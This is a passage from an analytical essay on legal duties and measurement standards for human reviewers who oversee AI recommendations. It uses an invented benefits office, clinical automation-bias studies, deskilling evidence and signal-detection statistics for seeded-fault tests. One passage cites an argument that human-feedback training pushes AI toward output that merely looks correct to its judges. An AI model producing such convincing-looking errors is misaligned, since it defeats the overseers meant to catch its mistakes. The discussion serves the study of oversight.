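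Even then, the Directive will do little for the families at the benefits office. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not a stopped payment by itself. Any claim under it would also be against the system's manufacturer, not the office that set the quota, unless the office had made or substantially modified the system. A patient would have a much better chance of a successful claim if a defective program had missed their brain haemorrhage.

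### Would B escape?

One worry is that careless people will blame their employers. If only the office has a duty, B seems to have no reason to open the next file.

But B can still owe a duty to her employer if the office has a duty too. The office can compensate the family and still discipline B, as long as her shift allowed her to do the work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against making scapegoats of people for failures outside their control, but that warning does not cover B's failure to open the file, which she could easily have done.

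A duty on the organisation also raises the question of how an approval could take effect when B had not read the file. The office could have software that accepts an approval only after the reviewer has opened the documents. This would prevent an absent-minded lapse, although B could still open a file and not read it. If the logs showed that B regularly approved files unread and no manager acted, the office would be in much the same position as Uber with its unwatched video. If this was her first lapse in a well-run office, most of the blame would be hers, though the office, as her employer, would normally still have to compensate the family.

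A more serious worry concerns the people above B. When a public office pays a fine, the money comes from the public, and the manager who set the quota may lose nothing. A commentary in Lawfare similarly argues that rules focused on AI products let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they cause, and that negligence law is better because it directs attention to the people who create and manage AI systems. An organisational duty could have the same weakness unless someone in the organisation has to answer for the decisions that shape oversight.

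### A's employer

The office assigned A to review files without finding out what he could detect, although it could have tested him on files with known errors. It gave him less than half the time experienced American caseworkers needed for a narrower check. If it knew about the missing payslip pages and did not tell him, it also withheld information he needed. Under an organisational standard, the office is probably in breach even if A did his best.

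The family would still have to show that the breach caused its loss. The quota alone would be a weak explanation, because an ordinary reviewer working at the same speed would have caught the error. If the error came from a missing page, more time would not have helped A, but a warning or a repair might have. If he catches errors of every kind about half the time, the family would do better to argue that the office should have tested him and given him a second reviewer.

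Because this claim concerns how the office arranged the review, the family could pursue it even if the law excused A, but it is less certain that a court would accept it. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that plaintiffs may allege duties to ensure meaningful oversight and to train users, but courts have to decide whether those duties exist.

Some legislators have begun to address employers' conduct directly. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling human oversight mechanisms for AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). The article suggests that letting staff's judgment decline through over-reliance on AI might also break the law. That reading seems to stretch the wording, but a manager who prohibited overrides, as some did in Poland's job centres, would come much closer to breaking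 such a ban.

### An organisational rule for the benefits office

A human-in-the-loop rule based on this standard might read:

1. The office may use AI recommendations to refuse, reduce or stop payments only after a trial with its own reviewers, at the normal workload, shows that their review prevents more harm than it causes. It must publish the results and obtain approval from an elected body.
2. The office may not increase the daily quota or significantly change the system without a new trial.
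3. The software must reject any approval from a reviewer who has not opened the original documents. The office must check the logs every month and act on signs of careless review.
4. The provider must tell the office about known faults, and the office must tell its reviewers. Until the provider repairs a fault, the office must handle the affected files without the AI recommendation.
5. If a wrong recommendation costs a family its payment, the office must restore the money. It must also compensate the family for any further loss unless it proves that it followed this rule and that no reviewer was negligent.
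6. A named senior manager must approve the quota and answer for it. The office may still discipline a reviewer who carelessly approves a file.

The third clause would have stopped B from approving without reading. The first clause might not have revealed A's weakness, because a trial of ten reviewers that included him could still succeed on average. The office would need each reviewer's results to find it.

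The result of the trial also depends on how the office weighs different mistakes. If every mistake counts equally, an ordinary reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 5% makes things worse, because the 2 missed errors and nearly 10 false alarms outnumber the system's original 8 errors. But if a false alarm costs $20 in delay and a wrongly stopped payment costs $600, review prevents $3,600 of harm a day for about $200 in delays and $600 in staff time. An office that wanted to drop its reviewers could choose figures that justify doing so, which is a good reason to have someone outside the office approve them.

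## Do training and experience predict who catches AI errors?

The invented case leaves out how long Reviewers A and B have worked at the benefits office and what qualifications they hold. An employer who had never seen their results would probably ask about both. A common professional standard relies on certificates, job titles and years of service as the usual evidence that someone is an ordinary qualified member of a role. Requiring these credentials makes oversight more reliable only if people who have them catch more faults. If A were the office's longest-serving caseworker, a rule requiring experience would have kept him in his post.

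Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians have clear grades of seniority and researchers can often establish the right answer. Researchers typically give clinicians a set of cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, to see who notices the errors. These planted errors are called *seeded faults*.

### Seniority and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one of the best-known of these experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion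 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Very experienced readers overcame a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still went wrong more often than not. This complicates the common practice of judging professionals against an ordinary qualified peer. If a radiologist follows a wrong suggestion and misses a cancer, the patient would have to show that an ordinary qualified radiologist would have caught it. The defendant could reply that most very experienced radiologists would have missed it too. A court would have to decide whether to compare the defendant with an ordinary radiologist who had seen the AI's suggestion or with one who had not.

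The percentages do not apply directly to hospitals. As Sánchez points out, the experiment did not use a real AI product, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems that clinics use. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how many errors they would miss in ordinary screening.

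Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a larger benefit from seniority. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) 15 invented breast cases, each a written report with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each resident, the estimate was off by 33 to 80 percentage points in about half the cases. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a placement in breast imaging.

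| Experiment | Group | Correct answers with right advice | Correct answers with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: rating mammograms | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: choosing what to do next | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

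The early-stage residents did worst on the most serious errors, when the AI wrongly gave a cancer a lower risk. The share of them who chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48% in these cases. Advanced residents barely changed their answers and had very little confidence in the wrong estimates.

These trainees may have resisted the AI's errors better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists because their task was easier. The residents read descriptions of the findings instead of looking at images, so they could spot a wrong estimate by comparing it with the written description. That is closer to what a benefits reviewer does with a payslip. But the residents answered an online form unsupervised, could take as long as they liked, and might have consulted someone. A benefits reviewer working to a daily quota has none of those advantages. The experiment also cannot separate the effect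 of two more years in training from that of the breast imaging placement, because all the advanced residents had both.

The residents did not always act on the errors they noticed. In 19.4% of the answers that gave the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, the resident still followed the AI when choosing what to do next. A reviewer could similarly see that a payslip contradicts a recommendation and approve the recommendation anyway. A test that only asked people to spot errors would miss this weakness.

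Students were also more vulnerable to AI errors in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students.

Reviewers may find it even harder to notice what an AI system leaves out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The readers were working screeners, but the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. The missing payslip pages at the benefits office are a similar omission, since nothing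 on the screen shows a reviewer that there was a second page.

### Errors that people would have made anyway

An overseer who approves a wrong output may have deferred to the machine or made the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion made a first diagnosis that matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the researchers generated a wrong suggestion but hid it, physicians still made the matching mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Some cases are hard for both people and machines, so the rate at which overseers agree with wrong outputs overstates how much the system misled them.

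Measuring people without AI first gives a fairer comparison. In a simulated diagnosis study, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) collected 1,338 decisions about wound photographs from 223 physicians and nurses. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that correct AI advice raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved alone. A probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less, so the figure probably refers to odds. A tenfold increase in odds would take someone from being right half the time to being right about 91% of the time.

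Whether the advice was correct affected the result more than any characteristic of the person receiving it. This supports the organisational argument that improving the system can do more than replacing the reviewer. But the study may exaggerate how badly an overseer would do. In an earlier paper on the same kind of task, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking et al. told participants about the recommendations but did not say that some could be wrong, whereas an overseer would know this from the start. Liu and colleagues, citing the earlier paper, report that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong advice more often, so qualifications still made some difference.

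Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. If that finding is right, experience of working with AI may matter less than how readily a person defers to advice from anyone.

### 140 radiologists and their CVs

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether training and experience predict how well someone works with AI. It analysed the work of 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding in chest X-rays, with and without AI. For each finding, a radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was present. The error was the distance between this probability and the reference answer, and the benefit of AI was the reduction in that error.

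AI affected the radiologists differently, moving some 1.4 points closer to the right answer and others 1.3 points further away. When they worked alone, their average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues tried to predict who would gain, based on whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. They then split the radiologists into those predicted to gain more and those predicted to gain less. The first group gained 0.07 points and the second gained 0.09, which is no real difference. Perfect prediction would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from a group that lost 0.36.

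Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. A radiologist who happens to misjudge a case alone will probably do better on it the next time, with or without help, so measuring skill and benefit on the same cases makes AI seem to help weaker readers more. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the link was no longer statistically significant. An office could make the same mistake if it gave AI to the reviewers with the worst results last month and credited the software when they improved.

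AI errors did have a clear effect. Inaccurate predictions made the radiologists' performance worse overall and on half of the individual findings.

### Why experience can help on average but reveal little about one person

Yu's result seems to contradict Dratsch's, where seniority made a large difference. This is partly because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues looked at what readers did when the advice was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of AI over all cases, most of which do not require an overseer to reject anything. A reader who ignored AI altogether would never be misled by it, but would also not benefit from its correct advice.

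*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern among 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. They judged whether skin lesions in 24 sets of images were benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When a dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%. But when the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. They gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, so AI advice improved their accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

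More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, which may protect patients from a faulty system but also deprives them of good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining the esophagus for disease, found that experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct first answer to a wrong one, even though the AI's suggestion was correct. Non-experts were more likely to fix a mistake after seeing a correct suggestion. If experience mainly makes people less willing to accept advice, it can lead them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, and an experiment that reports results only for wrong advice will make experience look more useful than it is.

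The other part of the explanation is that two groups can have different averages and still overlap, which would be true even if everyone measured the same thing. Suppose ten experienced benefits reviewers catch 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 of the day's 8 errors, and ten new reviewers catch 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The experienced reviewers average 5.6 and the new ones 4.7. An office that hired only experienced reviewers would catch almost one more error for every 200 files than an office that hired only new ones, which is a worthwhile gain.

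Suppose the office has to choose between one experienced reviewer and one new one without seeing their results. Of the 100 pairs, the experienced reviewer is better in 59, no different in 18 and worse in 23. If the job requires a catch rate of 75%, admitting all the experienced reviewers and none of the new ones will let in four people who fall short and exclude three who meet the requirement.

There is some evidence of this kind of variation among real clinicians. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites an earlier experiment led by Gaube in which substantial subgroups of both radiologists and physicians with less expertise in radiology repeatedly followed incorrect advice. Having the right specialism for the task did not protect every radiologist from this error.

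So a credential can be a sensible minimum in a rule that covers thousands of overseers, even if it is poor evidence about A. An inspector who takes "necessary competence" in the AI Act to mean qualifications would learn something about the average quality of an office's reviewers, but very little about which of them to worry about. To find that out, the inspector would need each reviewer's own results, which may be hard to measure precisely.

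### Training people to expect mistakes

Even if years of service are a weak guide to who catches AI errors, a course on how AI fails might help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, studied physicians who had taken one. Sánchez reports that 44 physicians completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme before working through six written cases, with the option of consulting a language model's suggestions. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the assessors who graded the answers did not know which group a physician was in.

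The physicians who received flawed advice reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect them, even though they were free not to consult the model. But the trial does not show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done much worse.

The same gap makes it hard to judge the recent weakening of the AI Act's literacy duty, which may have reduced safety if the courses help people catch errors, but will have made little difference if they don't. Neither the trial of trained physicians nor Yu's finding on familiarity with AI tools resolves this, because people can use a tool without having studied its faults.

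Passing a skills test may not be enough protection either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified tissue samples. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a practice round or got more than half of the first phase wrong. Still, those who worked with a biased AI misclassified 2.2 of ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 among those who worked alone. A benefits office that tested A only on files without AI recommendations could therefore overestimate how well he would do his job.

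The results for advanced residents suggest that training in the subject itself might help more than general instruction about AI, but the experiment could not isolate its effect. The most promising step for the benefits office may be to tell reviewers that the system drops the second page of scanned payslips, which gives them something more specific to look for than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. This is a plausible guess, and the office could test it by giving the payslip warning to half its reviewers and comparing how many missing pages each half found.

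### Can working with AI erode the skill?

Experience might also lose value if people gain it while a machine does part of the work, because an overseer who stops practising may become worse at finding what the machine misses. Psychologists and doctors call this *deskilling*. The most discussed evidence for it concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

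In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four centres in Poland that had introduced such a tool. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed *without* AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

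If using AI caused the decline, that would be troubling, because these doctors had long experience and the decline took only months. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so the two periods might have differed in patients, season or other circumstances. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

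| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. The inexperienced doctors had higher detection rates than the experienced ones in every phase, which counts against using the number of past procedures as a credential. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced doctors may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of the polyps.

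Both studies may be right. In Poland, the doctors were still using AI in some examinations while the researchers measured how they performed in others. In Norway, the researchers took the tool away before measuring performance, and any loss of skill may have faded by then, a possibility Pedersen and colleagues raise themselves. A benefits reviewer is in the Polish doctors' position, because the office has no plans to remove the system and the reviewer must catch its faults while using it every day.

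In Norway, six doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of this variation must be chance. One experienced doctor's detection rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, but the second figure comes from only 47 examinations, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors had also had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI did not decline either. In that study, doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving, while those who found few did not change significantly.

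The evidence is therefore mixed, but even a temporary loss of skill would matter under the common professional standard, which compares a reviewer with the ordinary member of the role. If everyone in the role slowly became worse at reading a file unaided, the standard would fall without anyone having decided to lower it. An organisational duty would at least give someone a reason to check for this decline, for instance by having reviewers regularly decide some files before they see the AI's recommendation.

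### From the clinic to the benefits office

It is unclear how much of this applies to a caseworker reviewing files. Outside medicine, Green's evidence suggests that people in general oversee algorithms badly, but it doesn't show whether experienced people do it better than new ones.

Caseworkers have one advantage over radiologists, because they can check the AI's figure against a payslip. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to check independently. Experience might matter less for caseworkers than for radiologists, because a new recruit can compare two numbers as well as a veteran can. Spotting a misapplied benefit rule is more like diagnosis, so a long career might help a great deal with that task.

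The caseworker probably finds errors harder to catch because they are rare. Only 4% of recommendations at the benefits office are wrong, whereas Dratsch's readers saw wrong suggestions on 30% of the test images after the first ten, and the residents saw them in about half their cases. Learned carelessness is more likely when errors are rare, so overseers may do better in the experiments than in an ordinary week. But they could also do worse, because participants know that nobody will lose an income if they are wrong.

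Some faults are also impossible for an individual to detect, whatever their training or experience. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without discovering this because each of them saw the alerts one patient at a time, and more years on the ward would not have shown them the totals.

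A fairly simple experiment would be useful for the benefits office. Reviewers with different lengths of service would check the same files at their normal pace, with about one planted fault in every 25 recommendations. They would also check similar files without AI for comparison. The office would need to count false alarms as well as catches, and report misapplied rules separately from missing pages. A caseworker with 20 years' service might find nearly all the misapplied rules but none of the missing pages if the files she learned on were always complete.

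## Can one person's ability to catch faults be measured?

The most direct way to find out whether Reviewer A is good enough for his job would be to give him files with known errors and count how many he catches. The entry condition for reviewers depends on a test like this, and so does any inspector who reads "necessary competence" in the AI Act as a fact about the person assigned. Such a test can distinguish a weak reviewer from an ordinary one, but it requires more files than an employer might expect. The tester also has to count false alarms, and the result may not hold for another kind of error or for the next version of the system.

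### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to overseers, began as a way to analyse how people detect faint physical signals, such as tones. An overseer's evidence is similarly uncertain. Wrong recommendations tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but an unusual payslip can make a correct recommendation look wrong, and a recommendation with a small mistake can look correct. The overseer has to choose a threshold of suspicion and flags any recommendation that exceeds it.

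In the theory, *sensitivity* is how well someone can tell faulty outputs from correct ones, and *response bias* is how readily they report an error. Learning that the system drops payslip pages may increase a reviewer's sensitivity. Hearing that the manager is angry about last month's errors may only make the reviewer flag more outputs, both faulty and correct.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, points out that a single accuracy score cannot separate these two changes. The AI can also shift a person's threshold. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an analyst who receives a recommendation judges it together with the task, which affects how much evidence seems sufficient.

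In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for correct outputs and another bell curve, of the same width but further along the scale, for faulty ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the two rates:

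*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre.

Suppose Reviewer C catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct recommendations. Her threshold lies 1.282 standard deviations above the centre of the correct recommendations, because 10% of them exceed it, and 0.674 below the centre of the wrong ones, because 75% of those exceed it. Her *d′* is the distance between the two centres, about 1.96. Reviewer D catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 25% of correct recommendations. His threshold lies 0.674 above the centre of the correct recommendations and 1.282 below the centre of the wrong ones, so his *d′* is the same.

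D has a higher catch rate than C because he is more suspicious, but he is no better at telling errors from correct decisions. Over five days at the benefits office, with 40 errors among 1,000 files, C would catch 30 errors and hold up 96 correct decisions, while D would catch 36 and hold up 240. If a wrongly stopped payment costs a family $600 and a false alarm costs $20, D's extra catches are worth $3,600 and his extra false alarms cost $2,880. At $30 per false alarm, they would cost $4,320, and C would be the better reviewer. The office can decide which trade-off it prefers and tell both reviewers what threshold to use for flagging a file.

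| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 75% | 10% | 1.96 |
| D | 90% | 25% | 1.96 |
| A | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |
| Ordinary qualified reviewer | 75% | 5% | 2.32 |
| B, when she reads the files | 87.5% | 5% | 2.80 |

A could raise his catch rate to 75% just by flagging more readily, without getting any better at his job. He would then wrongly flag about one correct recommendation in six, or 32 a day instead of fewer than 10. An entry condition therefore needs a limit on false alarms. Requiring people to catch at least 75% of errors with at most 5% false alarms means requiring a *d′* of at least 2.32 and a suitable threshold. C and D both have a lower *d′*, so no change of threshold would let them pass. Someone with B's sensitivity who failed because she flagged too little would need only a clearer instruction.

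At a *d′* of zero, the two curves coincide and the overseer is guessing. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten expert reviewers came close to zero, judging deceptive reports on cyber threats to be genuine about as often as authentic ones. The sample is small, but if the result is right, telling such reviewers to be more suspicious would make them reject more authentic reports along with the deceptive ones.

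### What the number leaves out

The calculation assumes that all errors are of roughly the same kind. If A catches 4 of 5 misapplied rules but no missing payslip pages, his *d′* for misapplied rules is about 2.49, higher than the ordinary reviewer's overall figure. If he flags files with missing pages no more often than correct ones, his *d′* for missing pages is zero. His overall value of 1.64 matches neither, and an office that relied on it would either bar him from work he does well or let him approve files he cannot judge.

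A reviewer's score also depends on how the task displays information. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. One experiment varied what participants learned beforehand, and the other varied how the information appeared during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat successful error detection as dependent on both the overseer's capability and how detectable the errors are.

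If one overseer scores badly on a screen where his colleagues do well, he probably needs help. If nearly everyone scores badly, the office should look at the screen first. The same test can serve both an individual standard and an organisational one, provided the office compares the results before blaming anybody.

A good *d′* also doesn't show that a reviewer is careful. It measures competence only if the reviewer was trying, and a record from ordinary work reflects both competence and diligence. If B approved one file in ten without reading it, her catch rate would fall from 87.5% to 78.75% and her false-alarm rate from 5% to 4.5%. Her measured *d′* would fall from 2.80 to 2.49, even though her ability had not changed.

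### How many faults does a test need?

Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 seeded faults. The obvious conclusion is that he or she catches 75% of errors, but a person who really catches 60% could get the same result with a little luck. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. One common version, the Wilson interval, has these limits at the 95% level:

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*)

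Here *p* is the share of faults caught and *n* is the number of faults in the test. For 15 faults caught out of 20, the interval runs from about 53% to 89%. It includes B's true catch rate, and its lower end is just above A's. For 150 out of 200, it runs from about 69% to 80%.

A reviewer's false-alarm rate is easier to measure than their catch rate because most outputs are correct. In a test of 500 files with 20 errors, a reviewer who wrongly flagged 24 of the 480 correct files would have a false-alarm rate of 5%, with an interval from about 3% to 7%. The catch rate would be much less certain because it would be based on only the 20 files with errors.

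Even with an interval, an employer still has to decide whether a reviewer passes, and that decision depends on the pass mark. The table shows each reviewer's chance of passing, assuming that all the faults are equally hard to catch and that catching one does not affect the chance of catching another.

| Test and pass mark | A (really catches 50%) | Ordinary reviewer (75%) | B (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
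| 15 of 20 faults | 2% | 62% | 97% |
| 13 of 20 faults | 13% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 38 of 60 faults | 3% | 98% | Over 99% |

Setting the pass mark at the ordinary reviewer's own rate works badly. On the 20-fault test that mark is 15, and on average nearly four in ten ordinary reviewers would fail. Adding faults to the test would not solve this, because someone whose true rate equals the mark will fail about half the time however long the test is. Lowering the mark to 13 would let most of those who failed pass, but A would also pass about one time in eight. A 60-fault test with a mark of 38 separates A from the ordinary reviewer well.

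The test still could not rank reviewers of similar ability. To tell a reviewer who catches 75% of faults from one who catches 80%, an office would need to test each on hundreds of faults, and even then the result might be wrong. This is a reason not to adjust each reviewer's legal duty to their exact ability. It is less of a problem for an entry condition, which only has to exclude people who fall well short.

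At the benefits office's normal rate of one fault in 25 files, a test with 60 faults would take 1,500 files, or seven and a half days of one reviewer's work, and a test with 200 faults would take 25 working days. Qualifying A for some kinds of file and not others would take longer, because each kind of fault needs its own sample. In a 20-fault test with the usual mixture, only 7 or 8 faults would be missing pages. If he missed all 8, his true catch rate for missing pages could still be as high as 32%.

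The office could save time by putting an error in every second file, but reviewers' catch rates would then probably look better than on an ordinary day. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) note in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* that people's sense of how common something is affects how readily they report it, so reviewers who keep finding errors will probably flag more. In theory, this should affect *d′* less, which is another reason to report it alongside the catch rate.

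### Exams, drills and hidden tests

Some occupations already test individuals on rare and serious faults, though their methods measure different things. Airport X-ray screeners see images of threats that software inserts into luggage scans. Mammography readers work through test sets and must read a minimum number of images. Nuclear reactor operators requalify on simulators.

Readers know when they are working through a test set, so it shows what they can find when trying. It would reveal A's weakness but probably not B's. A projected threat image appears during ordinary work, when the screener may be tired or bored, so it tests competence and diligence together. A simulator can also test what people do after they notice a fault, which would matter for reviewers like the radiology residents who recognised an AI error and still followed the AI's advice on the next step. A minimum volume requires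 practice but doesn't test performance, so a reader can meet it while repeatedly missing the same kind of cancer.

The benefits office could use both an announced exam and hidden faults. Someone who does well in the exam but badly on the hidden faults may be careless, overworked or both. But if B skipped one file in ten, her two catch rates would differ by less than 9 percentage points, and even 200 faults in each test would barely be enough to detect the difference. Logs showing which files she never opened would provide better evidence sooner.

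Planting hidden faults in a live system requires precautions. If a reviewer approves a planted recommendation to stop a payment, the software has to intercept it before a family loses its money. The office also has to allow time for the extra files, or the test will add to the workload being examined.

None of this justifies a pass mark unless people who score well also catch more real faults at work. Several features of an AI overseer's job make that harder to show.

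### Seeded faults and real ones

Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. If staff invent the files, a reviewer may recognise a repeated surname or an unnaturally tidy payslip and slow down, so the score would measure how well the reviewer spots tests. Staff also tend to plant the kinds of mistakes that people make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors in research may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback pushes a system towards output that looks correct to the people judging it. A payslip figure is much simpler than a research finding, but a language model that writes a persuasive reason for stopping a payment could cause the same difficulty.

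*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much the choice of faults can affect reviewers' scores, although the reviewers it tested were AI systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A benchmark without omissions would have made all the systems look better. In the benefits office, a test that left out missing payslip pages would likewise make A look better.

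Litvak did not count false positives, so nobody can calculate a *d′* from his figures. A system that flagged every paragraph might find most of the planted errors. He also says it is unknown how well his mixture of errors matches that in real papers.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on software security, proposes a "coincident-failure ratio" that can measure the mismatch. Applied to a human reviewer, it compares the share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses with the share missed among errors from another source, such as planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that the AI's errors are no harder for this reviewer to catch than the others.

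Suppose 4% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer misses 25% of planted errors. If real errors were as hard to catch as planted ones, 1% of all recommendations would be wrong and still get through. If a thorough check finds that 2% do, the ratio of actual to expected misses is 2, and the reviewer catches 50% of real errors at work, compared with 75% of planted errors in the test.

The thorough check takes the most time. An ordinary reviewer at the benefits office approves about 184 recommendations a day, 2 of them wrongly, so a second person would have to recheck roughly 1,840 approvals to find 20 missed errors. At 5 minutes each, that is more than 150 hours of work to measure one reviewer. An office could more reasonably calculate the ratio for all its reviewers together and use it to correct their individual scores, but this assumes that real errors are equally deceptive for everyone.

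Offices could also wait for real errors to come to light. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record what kind of human review each piece of AI-produced research and development work received, what defects emerged later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. Nobody has to invent faults for such a record, but it includes only those that somebody discovered. A family whose payments stop by mistake will usually complain, whereas one that receives too much may not notice or may say nothing. A reviewer who misses overpayments would therefore look better on the record than one who misses underpayments.

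### When the system changes

Even an accurate score can go out of date as soon as the AI system or its settings change. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people tried to spot cases where a face recognition system had matched two different people. Even untrained reviewers caught some of these mistakes, but how many they caught depended on the algorithm and its settings. At the strictest setting, where the algorithm would wrongly match about one pair of strangers in 100,000, reviewers' detection rates were less than half those at looser settings.

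This is probably because a strict system rejects the easy cases, so the remaining false matches are between people who look very much alike. An improvement in the AI can therefore lower an overseer's catch rate, and someone who passed the test could later fail it despite being just as skilled and careful.

This complicates the common professional standard as well as the individual one. A court that compares A with an ordinary reviewer has to ask what that reviewer would have caught from the version in use that day, and old test results may not show this. For the entry condition, Ghanem's advice to repeat the measurement whenever a model changes is sensible but time-consuming. If the provider updated the benefits system every month, a 60-fault test at the normal error rate would take up more than a third of each reviewer's time.

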